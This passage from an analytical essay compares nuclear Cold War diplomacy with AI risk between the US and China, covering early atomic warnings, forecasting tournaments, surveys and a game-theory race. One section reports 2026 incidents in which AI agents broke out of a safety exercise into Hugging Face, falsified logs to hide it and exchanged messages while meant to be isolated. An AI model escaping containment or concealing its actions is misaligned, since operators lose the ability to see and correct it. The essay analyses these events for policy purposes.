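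Truman told the public three days later. His statement, which the Truman Library (1949) reproduces, referred to "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union and avoided the word "bomb". The Soviet government, which had hoped to keep the test secret, suggested that the noise came from construction blasting and hinted that it had possessed the weapon since 1947. According to *GRAVE DOUBTS HELD*, a newspaper report from that autumn, British scientists doubted the blasting explanation and pointed out that a country able to blast with atomic energy could make a bomb anyway.

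Truman himself was one of the doubters. He had just called nuclear war irrational, yet soon after leaving office in January 1953, he told an interviewer, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads* pointed out that his own administration had announced three Soviet explosions. A congressional committee replied that a board of leading physicists had examined the evidence and agreed unanimously.

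Truman's doubts do not seem to have slowed American policy. The Soviet test helped prompt NSC 68, a government report of April 1950 that called for a massive increase in military spending. According to Burr, the bomb also made Stalin confident enough to back North Korea's invasion of the South. Washington already knew from Hiroshima what the weapon did. When it learned in 1949 that its enemy had one, it became more afraid of that enemy and responded by arming.

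### Warnings about a bomb nobody had seen

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, nobody had samples from a nuclear explosion to analyse. Scientists who warned of an atomic bomb relied on theory and small experiments, much as people who warn of superintelligence do today. Their experience is probably the closest nuclear precedent for the present state of AI.

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had been thinking about a nuclear chain reaction since 1933. By 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he was telling a British professor that his ideas could lead to an industrial revolution but might cause a disaster first. He proposed that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading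 British physicists did think it premature, since they considered his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

The discovery of uranium fission in December 1938 gave Szilard a better mechanism. By now in New York, he urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

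In the spring of 1939 Szilard and his friends persuaded several American laboratories and leading British physicists to agree to withhold fission results from publication. But Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris doubted that everyone would keep to such a pact and feared losing credit and funding if others published first. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, the number that determines whether a chain reaction is possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research programmes.

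That year Szilard also wrote the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged the United States to start work on a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). He had tried harder than anyone to keep the idea secret, but he ended up promoting it because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first.

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, followed the same reasoning in March 1940. In *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*, they told the British government that a "super-bomb" was possible, though "nobody has ever built a super-bomb yet". They calculated that it needed about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most easily. They had assumed that a neutron was about three times as likely to cause fission as it really is. This made their radius three times too small and their mass,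 which grows with the cube of the radius, nearly 30 times too small. They were still right that a bomb was possible, since an industrial country could produce the larger amount of uranium-235.

They advised Britain to keep the idea secret, in case a rumour set a German scientist thinking, and to start producing the bomb as soon as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with it. No shelter would be effective, they wrote, and "the most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar bomb". They thought the number of civilians it would kill might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. The memorandum helped to launch the British bomb project and then the Manhattan Project, according to the Bodleian Libraries' *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*.

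Soviet scientists were giving similar advice. Maslov (1941) urged the defence commissar in a letter to organise military work on atomic energy, citing recent research, much of it foreign. The next year Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that nuclear papers had disappeared from Western journals. He concluded that the West was building a bomb and wrote to Stalin recommending that the Soviet Union do the same, according to a biographical note by Scientific Russia.

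So the warnings produced secrecy and a race. The secrecy did hold Germany back in one respect. In 1940 American physicists withheld a measurement showing that carbon could be used to make a reactor work. German scientists got the same measurement wrong, gave up on carbon and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But Flerov's letter shows that secrecy can also alert a rival.

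The early warnings about the atomic bomb don't show that warnings about unseen dangers can never lead to mutual restraint. Szilard's pact was meant to exclude the dictatorships, so it could not have restrained Germany even if Joliot had joined, and Frisch and Peierls were writing to a country at war. The starting point is better now than in 1940, because the United States and China are at peace and AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio issue their warnings in public, where both governments can hear them. But Szilard's prediction of an industrial revolution and a disaster could easily be about AI, and a government that hears both parts has reason to speed up development as well as to stop it.

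The physicists could also test whether they were right. Frisch and Peierls named the quantity they were unsure about and said that a small amount of separated uranium would be enough to determine it. People who fear superintelligence have no such agreed experiment, so their warnings can stay in dispute much longer.

### Whether anyone would notice an AI threshold

Some strategists doubt that AI will ever demonstrate its power as clearly as the atomic bomb did in 1945. Iskander Rehman, in *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw?* (2025), an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that governments wrongly assume they will be able to see a rival approaching superintelligence. The first Soviet nuclear test released particles that a passing plane could collect, and even then some senior Americans needed persuading. A data centre would release no similar evidence. Rehman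 thinks neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to have good enough intelligence to tell when AI systems have become superintelligent or begun to improve themselves in a self-reinforcing loop. Governments would probably be slow to recognise superintelligence, especially if it did not resemble human intelligence.

Panda agrees that news of a breakthrough might spread slowly. He also raises the possibility that AI will have no "Hiroshima moment" at all, because the technology will improve in steps while companies and armies adopt it. In that case AI would change the world over decades, as electricity and aviation did. This differs from Rehman's claim, because a threshold that nobody can see could still be followed by sudden and enormous effects, whereas in Panda's second scenario there may be no threshold.

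Gradual change might not prevent a shared fear. Governments could learn from many small harms, and rivals can use the models each other's companies release, which Soviet scientists could not do with an American bomb. But people easily get used to small harms and can argue about what caused each one.

Rehman also considers the opposite case, in which the first superintelligence works as a "wonder weapon" that can disable an enemy's defences and command systems. Everyone would notice its use, but this would be a poor basis for restraint because one side would already have won, or both would have lost control. The Cold War rivals had the uncomfortable advantage of learning what atomic bombs do to cities from an attack on a third country, four years before they could attack each other with them.

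### The agent incidents of 2026

The best candidates so far for a demonstration of AI's dangers that falls short of catastrophe are the cases in 2026 when AI agents got into real computer systems without permission. The largest was in July. Voice of America, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached the government health data portal for its Medicare insurance scheme. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed cases of their own.

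The Hugging Face incident did little harm compared with Castle Bravo. The agents got into computer systems, but VOA's account mentions no injuries or physical damage. Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about how serious an incident must be before Washington and Beijing should notify each other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger notification. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, the Hugging Face incident might not have warranted notification.

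Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and only four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. But outsiders depended on OpenAI for much of the evidence. Japanese scientists could test the ash from the *Lucky Dragon* themselves, while records of an agent's actions are stored on company computers, and in this case the agents had tampered with some of them. A rival government would have to trust the company's account or obtain the records some other way.

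The agents' reasons are harder to interpret. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the exercise was scored, rather than to steal the answers. People who see the incident as proof of danger can point out that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, that hundreds of them worked together, and that they hid what they were doing. The concealment is probably the most worrying, because operators can't correct behaviour they don't know about. If more capable agents behaved the same way while connected to a power grid or a military network, the results could be much worse.

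The other reading is that these were failures of testing. Companies deliberately set agents difficult cybersecurity tasks, and OpenAI did not contain them properly. METR's finding about the scoring does not suggest that the agents wanted power or meant harm. OpenAI identified the problem, and better isolation might prevent a repeat. On this view, the incident is a good reason to improve containment but provides little evidence of whether such agents could end civilisation.

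Both readings are reasonable and partly compatible. The incident is strong evidence that a leading company can lose control of its agents for a few days, but much weaker evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. AI has no equivalent of the cube-root rule, so nobody can calculate what 700,000 better agents would do from what 700 did at Hugging Face.

A hypothetical example shows why evidence like this might not bring two governments to agreement. Suppose an official in one capital thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced agents will cause a disaster by escaping control, an official in the other thinks the chance is 60%, and an incident like the one in July is three times as likely if that danger is real as it is if testing is merely careless. By Bayes' rule, the incident should raise the first official's estimate to 25% and the second's to about 82%. Both are more worried, but they still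 disagree. Hiroshima left no room for such disagreement about whether atomic bombs worked, because one bomb could not have destroyed the city if they didn't.

The September agreement on a channel for reporting incidents suggests that officials in Washington took the possibility of accidents seriously, although the two governments had other reasons to talk. But Bessent's case for keeping an American lead in AI resembles the Joint Chiefs' 1954 argument that the United States should not stop nuclear testing because it was ahead.

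Beijing's view is harder to judge. Xi's call in Shenzhen to keep AI under human control would be a natural response to the incidents, but he could easily have made it without them. VOA names no Chinese targets, and the agents it describes were built with American models, so Chinese officials could treat the affair as evidence of American carelessness. Moscow could similarly regard the fallout from Castle Bravo as an American problem while continuing its own tests.

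The practical response has so far focused on the harm that people saw. OpenAI paused some of its training, and the experts VOA interviewed talked mostly about when and how to report an incident. This response follows the pattern of the test ban, and it might make escapes from testing rarer without changing how quickly either country builds more capable agents.

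## One feared war and several feared AI outcomes

During the Cold War, American and Soviet planners tried to prevent the same event, a nuclear war between their countries. It could start in only a few ways. A leader might order an attack because he hoped to gain from it, or because he believed the other side was about to strike. Or the chain of command might fail, for instance if a radar gave a false warning or an officer launched without authority.

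Because the list was so short, the two governments could look for a measure against each cause without having to agree on who was to blame for the Cold War. In an agreement signed in September 1971, each promised to improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches. Each also promised to tell the other at once about any unexplained incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion, and to announce any planned test of a missile that would fly beyond its borders in the other's direction.

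Officials who feared nuclear war disagreed about policy, and some wanted fewer weapons while others wanted more. But both camps said their policy would make nuclear war less likely, so they were arguing about the same question. Governments that worry about AI have several outcomes to prevent, and a policy that makes one less likely can make another more likely.

### Which policy follows from which danger

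A government that mainly fears its rival's dominance has reason to build faster and to slow the rival down. American limits on chip exports fit this fear, as do Trump's remarks after the September summit. He said that he did not want to "integrate" American and Chinese AI development and that the United States should keep its technological advantage, according to *中美同意建立AI对话机制* in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. China's latest five-year plan likewise calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks.

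Misuse by criminals or terrorists calls for tighter control over who can use the most capable models. A rival can help with this, because a gang that attacks hospitals threatens both countries, and their police can share information about it. The policy changes if a government suspects that the rival is behind the attacks. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reports that the Trump administration pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in response to a hacking incident linked to China. The administration still sought to restrict access, but the threat now included China.

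Loss of control gives rival countries the best reasons to slow down together. Developers in a hurry have less time to test and contain their systems, and an escaped agent could damage either country, no matter who built it. A government with this fear should also want its rival to learn from accidents, which competitors don't normally want for each other.

Preventing military escalation calls for rules that keep people in charge of weapons and for ways to talk in a crisis, but it does not require slowing AI development in general. Some commanders might even ask for faster systems because they expect the enemy to decide at machine speed.

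Governments can deal with domestic disorder largely on their own. China's 2023 rules, for example, require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites the subversion of state power. The US government has different domestic worries. In the November midterm elections, voters from both parties opposed unchecked data centre growth, KJZZ reported, and Trump advised communities to make the companies pay rather than turn them away. Neither government needs the other's help with these problems. Chinese officials who worry about political content also have an extra reason to keep American models out.

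These policies conflict most sharply over speed. In a hypothetical case, slowing down would cut the chance of a disastrous loss of control from 4% to 2%, but raise the chance of the rival's dominance from 10% to 20%. Two governments accept all four figures but weigh the harms differently. One thinks loss of control would be ten times as bad as the rival's dominance. If dominance counts as 1 unit of harm, slowing down prevents 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 units of expected harm and adds 0.1, so this government slows down. The other thinks loss of control would be only three times as bad. By its estimate, slowing down would prevent 0.06 units and add 0.1, so it carries on.

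Cold War leaders faced the same kind of choice, because measures that reduced the risk of war might have helped the other side dominate. But after the hydrogen bomb, nuclear war looked so much worse than most political defeats that leaders who weighed the two differently could still agree that avoiding war came first. There is not yet similar agreement about which AI outcome would be worst.

### Harm before deployment

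A nuclear warhead is very unlikely to cause a nuclear explosion unless somebody orders its use, even in a serious accident. When American bombers crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in their hydrogen bombs scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. The superpowers could therefore own tens of thousands of warheads and avoid the worst outcome by not firing them.

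A stored AI model is just as harmless, since it is a file of numbers. But developers have to run a model to train it or find out what it does, and they have to let an agent act to test it properly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a safety exercise and were not in military or commercial use.

Some people in Beijing have noticed this. *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, an article by Li Yan (李豔) for a Hong Kong news site, lists frontier models that broke out of their sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them, and models that searched for security holes on their own to gain access. Li directs the institute for technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank. The article is unofficial, but compared with Xi's general remarks, it is better evidence that Chinese experts see the incidents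 of 2026 as a common problem and not only as American carelessness.

Unreleased models can also do damage in less dramatic ways. A spy or criminal might steal one that its developer considers too dangerous to sell. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its own software might copy the model's mistakes into later products before any outsider has examined them.

Nuclear development also harmed people, including the islanders of Rongelap, who were exposed to fallout from the Castle Bravo test. But a test explosion is over in seconds, and its fallout drifts with the wind and decays, whereas an AI agent that escapes a test can keep acting, and its operators may not know where it is. The superpowers also had a remedy for harmful tests, the 1963 ban on atmospheric testing, which did not depend on restraint in war.

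Promises about use would therefore miss part of the danger from AI. The November understanding about human involvement in military operations would not have applied to the July incident. Both governments could keep it while a company on their territory lost control of a model in testing. Restraint on use would still be worthwhile because it would address military escalation, and limits on who may use released models would address much of the misuse. The remaining danger would depend mainly on how likely loss of control is.

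### What Washington and Beijing say they fear

The clearest joint statement, and one of the oldest, came in November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments evidently feared, or were willing to say they feared, that a machine might start a nuclear war.

This was an easy promise to make, since neither government seems to have wanted to hand the decision to a machine. It also has a gap, because AI can distort a nuclear decision without making it, as War on the Rocks points out. A president who ordered a launch because of a false warning from an AI system would still literally have kept the decision under human control.

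China had raised similar worries before the meeting in Lima. Its 2021 position paper on military AI, quoted in War on the Rocks, warned of "strategic miscalculation" and "escalation of conflicts". It also warned of damage to the global strategic balance, which could be a concern about a less stable world or a complaint about an American lead.

When Trump visited China in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying the two countries needed to work together on developing and governing the technology, but he did not say what they should fear from it.

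The accounts of the September summit in Washington are more informative because each government published its own. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the agreements as China reported them, and War on the Rocks quotes the official Chinese account of the leaders' meeting.

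| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |
| Dangers named when describing the talks | None | "Misuse and abuse", and AI escaping human control |

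The most visible dispute was over what to call the technology. On 22 September Trump announced that his administration would call it "super intelligence" because "artificial" made it sound "fake". After the summit he wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the new name, and the fact sheet recorded an agreement to use it. Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this, according to The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice of term and the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology developed.

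The dispute matters little for now, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for everything that Beijing calls AI. It could matter more if the two sides ever had to decide whether an event was serious enough to report. An "AI incident" might include any chatbot malfunction, but nothing could yet count as an "SI incident" in the researchers' sense, because no such system exists.

The more important difference, shown in the last row of the table, is that the Chinese account named dangers and the American one did not. This matches what the two leaders said in public. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump had written before the summit that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also," according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for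 AI incidents* (2026).

Trump apparently attributed his own view to Xi here, so he probably did not recognise what Xi feared. Some Chinese observers have also explained away American concern. Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. A Chinese official who believes this will treat an American warning about safety as a move in the competition.

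The Chinese government worries about a wider range of AI risks than the US government does. A text on Fudan University's website quotes Xi on AI's "intrinsic and derivative risks", apparently meaning risks from the technology itself and risks from its use. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary on the state-run news site China Economic Net, lists false information, leaks of personal data, algorithmic discrimination and malicious use. Disinformation is a concern in many countries, but in China it is also a matter of the ruling party's security.

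Xi has also warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). This is roughly the fear of dominance as seen by the country that is behind in chips. Li writes more bluntly that responsible countries must not use core technologies to apply pressure or stretch the idea of national security to block supply chains. In this account, the American export controls that Washington defends as protection against danger are one of the dangers.

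The two governments also disagree about who should manage the risks. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked Guo whether China was changing its position, suggesting that the new talks reflected the narrower American approach, which concentrated on safety and warnings. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and described super intelligence as "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

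### Where the two lists overlap

The two governments' fears overlap most on the possibility that an AI system might start a war. They agreed on a narrow version of this fear in 2024, and the understanding that Bessent announced after the Shenzhen summit extends it to major military operations in general. In the Chinese account of the summit, reported by Global Times, Xi spoke more broadly about safety risks and human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It is unclear whether a drone strike would count as a "major" operation.

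Both governments also object to misuse, as long as they do not have to say who is responsible for it. It is less clear whether they share a fear of losing control of AI. Chinese officials and state media often mention this risk. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, though his remark that the technology "may be too super" suggests some unease. American officials were also the first to propose the system for reporting incidents.

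The fear that the two governments most clearly share is therefore close to the old fear of nuclear war, with the military use of AI added as a new cause. It has little to do with how companies develop AI.

### The differing fears of the Cold War

A sceptic could object that the superpowers' fears differed too, yet they signed one agreement after another. Americans remembered Pearl Harbor and Soviet leaders remembered the German invasion of 1941, so both dreaded a surprise attack, but each expected it from the other side. Soviet leaders were especially afraid of a West Germany with nuclear weapons. American leaders worried more about the spread of nuclear weapons in general, and Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s.

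The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty supports the objection. In the early 1960s, the United States had proposed a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany. Moscow saw this as a way for West Germany to gain access to nuclear weapons. After Washington dropped the plan, a single treaty could address both Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany and Washington's fear that nuclear weapons would spread to many other countries. The two governments needed a measure that addressed both fears, but they did not need to agree on which fear mattered more.

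Differing fears could also block an agreement. In November 1958 experts from both blocs met in Geneva to discuss how to prevent surprise attacks. The Western delegations wanted a technical discussion of inspection and observation, while the Soviet side wanted to talk about reducing foreign troops in Europe and keeping nuclear weapons out of Germany. The two sides had different worries about surprise attack, and inspectors would have eased only the West's. The talks ended in December without an agreement.

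The objection is right that rivals can cooperate without identical fears. A promise to report escaped agents could work like the 1968 treaty, because an American official worried about Chinese hackers and a Chinese official worried about runaway American agents would both want to be told. Agreeing to slow development would be much harder. An American official who fears Chinese dominance above all would expect a pause to help China catch up. If China is as far behind in chips as Bessent says, it would also give up less by pausing, so a sincere Chinese proposal to slow down would be hard to tell from a self-interested one.

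## Disputed estimates of AI risk

How much a government will give up to avoid a disaster depends on how bad and how likely it thinks the disaster is. During the Cold War, officials largely agreed on how bad a nuclear war would be. Some argued about whether it would kill tens or hundreds of millions of people, and a few officers thought one side could still come out ahead, but by the 1960s hardly anyone who set policy expected less than a catastrophe. They never agreed on how likely a war was. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, who sat in the same meetings, later judged that the risk had been small.

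Sixty years later, forecasters in a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict rare events, disagreed about which past events to count when estimating the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. Forecasters usually start by asking how often something has happened before. Most of them answered "never", because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed far fewer people than the tournament's definition of a catastrophe required. Others counted every hostile use of a nuclear weapon, which gave one or two events in 77 years. One team noted that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

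Some of those who started from zero used the "rule of three": if something has not happened in *n* years, its yearly chance is probably no higher than 3/*n*. For 77 years, that gives a ceiling of about 3.9%. But a 3.9% risk every year until 2100 would mean about a 95% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by then. The record since 1945 is therefore compatible with both almost no danger and a near-certain nuclear catastrophe this century. Counting near misses doesn't help much, since forecasters have to guess how close each one came to war, and governments may still be keeping some of them secret.

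Experts disagree about whether the worst realistic outcome of AI is a wave of computer crime or the end of humanity, and about how likely each outcome is.

### The 2022 tournament

FRI held its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, finishing a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants included 89 "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. Over four stages, they discussed the questions in teams, tried to persuade each other and revised their forecasts.

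The organisers paid participants for predicting what the other participants would say, because they could not wait until 2100 to reward the best forecasts. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts. The nuclear figures come from FRI, and the AI figures come from an account that Hadshar wrote with the institute.

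| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Nuclear experts' estimate of the probability of a nuclear catastrophe was twice the superforecasters' estimate, while AI experts' estimate for an AI catastrophe was between five and six times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was almost twice as likely as an AI one, but the AI experts' estimate for an AI catastrophe was higher than the nuclear experts' estimate for a nuclear one.

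The contrast between nuclear and AI risk is smaller in the forecasts of extinction. The experts' figure for nuclear extinction was more than seven times the superforecasters', nearly as wide a ratio as for AI. FRI suggests that the two groups disagreed more about the effects of nuclear winter, a cooling caused by smoke from burning cities, than about the chance of a nuclear war. People therefore agree that a nuclear war would be terrible but disagree about how terrible it could get. The comparison is fairly weak evidence, because only 13 nuclear experts gave forecasts.

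The experts were not a random sample either. According to discussion of Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. The same discussion mentions a separate survey of the public, in which estimates of the chance of extinction fell by a factor of about a million when FRI asked for odds, such as 1 in 100, instead of a percentage. Experts and superforecasters probably have firmer views than the public, but nobody has shown that they are immune to this effect.

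The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that now have answers. The superforecasters and the AI experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and the AI experts had given 8.6%.

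Across all the resolved questions, which covered climate technology and weapons as well as AI, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals with better short-range forecasts did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-range risk. A good record of forecasting mathematics competitions may therefore be weak evidence that the experts are also right about whether machines will kill a tenth of humanity.

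### Why discussion did not settle it

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, reported that four months of discussion hardly changed either side's views. They found this puzzling on the assumption that participants weighed evidence as ideal reasoners would. It is easier to understand if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, especially when nobody will find out for decades whether they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the long run, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

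In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried again with 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking to each other. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they still disagreed.

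Both groups also thought there was roughly a 90% chance that, by 2100, AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, but they disagreed about what would happen next. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that killing every human would be hard even for a very capable machine. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

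The groups also differed about what counts as evidence. The sceptics distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, but said they would change their minds if AI showed dangerous abilities in practice, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems follow human intentions, so research that reassured one group might not reassure the other. FRI looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030, and expected the answer to one of the best it found to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

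The agent incidents of 2026 were closer to the kind of evidence sceptics want than anything available in 2023, but a sceptic could still object that the agents did not threaten anyone's life. Experts also dispute how well tests of dangerous abilities work.

### Newer surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published the fourth round of its survey in September 2026. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5% in 2023. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, reports a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

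The 10% and the tournament experts' 12% measure different things. A permanent loss of human power need not kill anyone, so it might not count as a catastrophe in the tournament. The survey invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, received replies from about 10%, and analysed 1,580 of them. The survey paper suggests that the sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences used to find names. The answers date from December 2024, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to the incidents of 2026.

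Another result from the survey shows how much wording can matter. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when every occupation could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. The questions sound almost equivalent, but the answers are 56 years apart, and the people who ran the survey could not fully explain why. If researchers can be this inconsistent about when AI will arrive, their estimates of whether it will end humanity deserve even less weight.

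Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 round. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If others refused for the same reason, the survey would overstate how worried researchers are. Who answers can matter even more than how the questions are worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar question put to the audience of an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. This result doesn't measure public opinion, because the question was slightly different and the audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk.

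Estimates of AI risk vary widely even among famous experts. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for their work on the methods behind today's AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Bengio's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe as 20%, Hinton's as between 10% and 20%, and LeCun's as below 0.01%. They may have defined catastrophe differently, but that seems unlikely to explain a thousandfold difference.

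In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In 2022 the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%. Hubinger works with the most advanced models and has seen four years of progress since the superforecasters made their estimates, but people who devote their careers to a danger tend to have thought it serious from the start.

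People can agree on a policy even if their estimates of the risk differ. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Someone who thinks the risk is 5% and someone who thinks it is 50% might both want this. A government has a harder choice than a researcher answering a survey, because it must consider what its rival will do if it slows down.

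### An illustrative race between two states

The scores in this example are invented. Two governments each decide whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. Winning alone is worth 100 to a government, and losing is worth −60. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each scores 20. If both hold back, each scores 10. A disaster would leave each with −1,000, and its probability is *p* whether one government races or both do.

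A government that races alone can expect 100(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*, or 100 − 1,100*p*. If both race, each can expect 20 − 1,020*p*. A government that holds back while its rival races can expect −60 − 940*p*, because the disaster would hit it too.

When *p* is below about 1%, both governments do better by racing than by holding back together, so they have nothing to negotiate. Between 1% and 8.2%, both would gain from mutual restraint, but each would gain even more by cheating, which is the Prisoner's Dilemma again. Above 8.2%, a government that cheats scores 100 − 1,100*p*, which is less than the 10 it scores if both hold back. Each then prefers to hold back if its rival does, but still races if its rival races, because holding back alone would not prevent the disaster and would also mean losing the race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side will cooperate if it is sure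 enough that the other will.

Suppose one government thinks *p* is 2% and the other thinks it is 12%, which are close to the tournament's two median estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe.

| Outcome for a government | Score if it believes 2% | Score if it believes 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| Both race | −0.4 | −102.4 |
| It races alone | 78 | −32 |
| It holds back alone | −78.8 | −172.8 |

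The two governments face the same technology but have different incentives. The first, which believes there is a 2% chance of disaster, does better by racing whatever its rival does. The second, which believes the chance is 12%, would hold back if it could count on the first to do the same. But it knows the first government's estimate and expects it to race, so it races too, because its payoff is −102.4 if it races and −172.8 if it holds back alone.

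If the second government did not know its rival's estimate, it would hold back only if it thought the rival was at least 63% likely to do the same. If its own estimate were 20% instead of 12%, that threshold would fall to about 33%. More fear can therefore make up for less trust, but only if the rival is afraid enough too.

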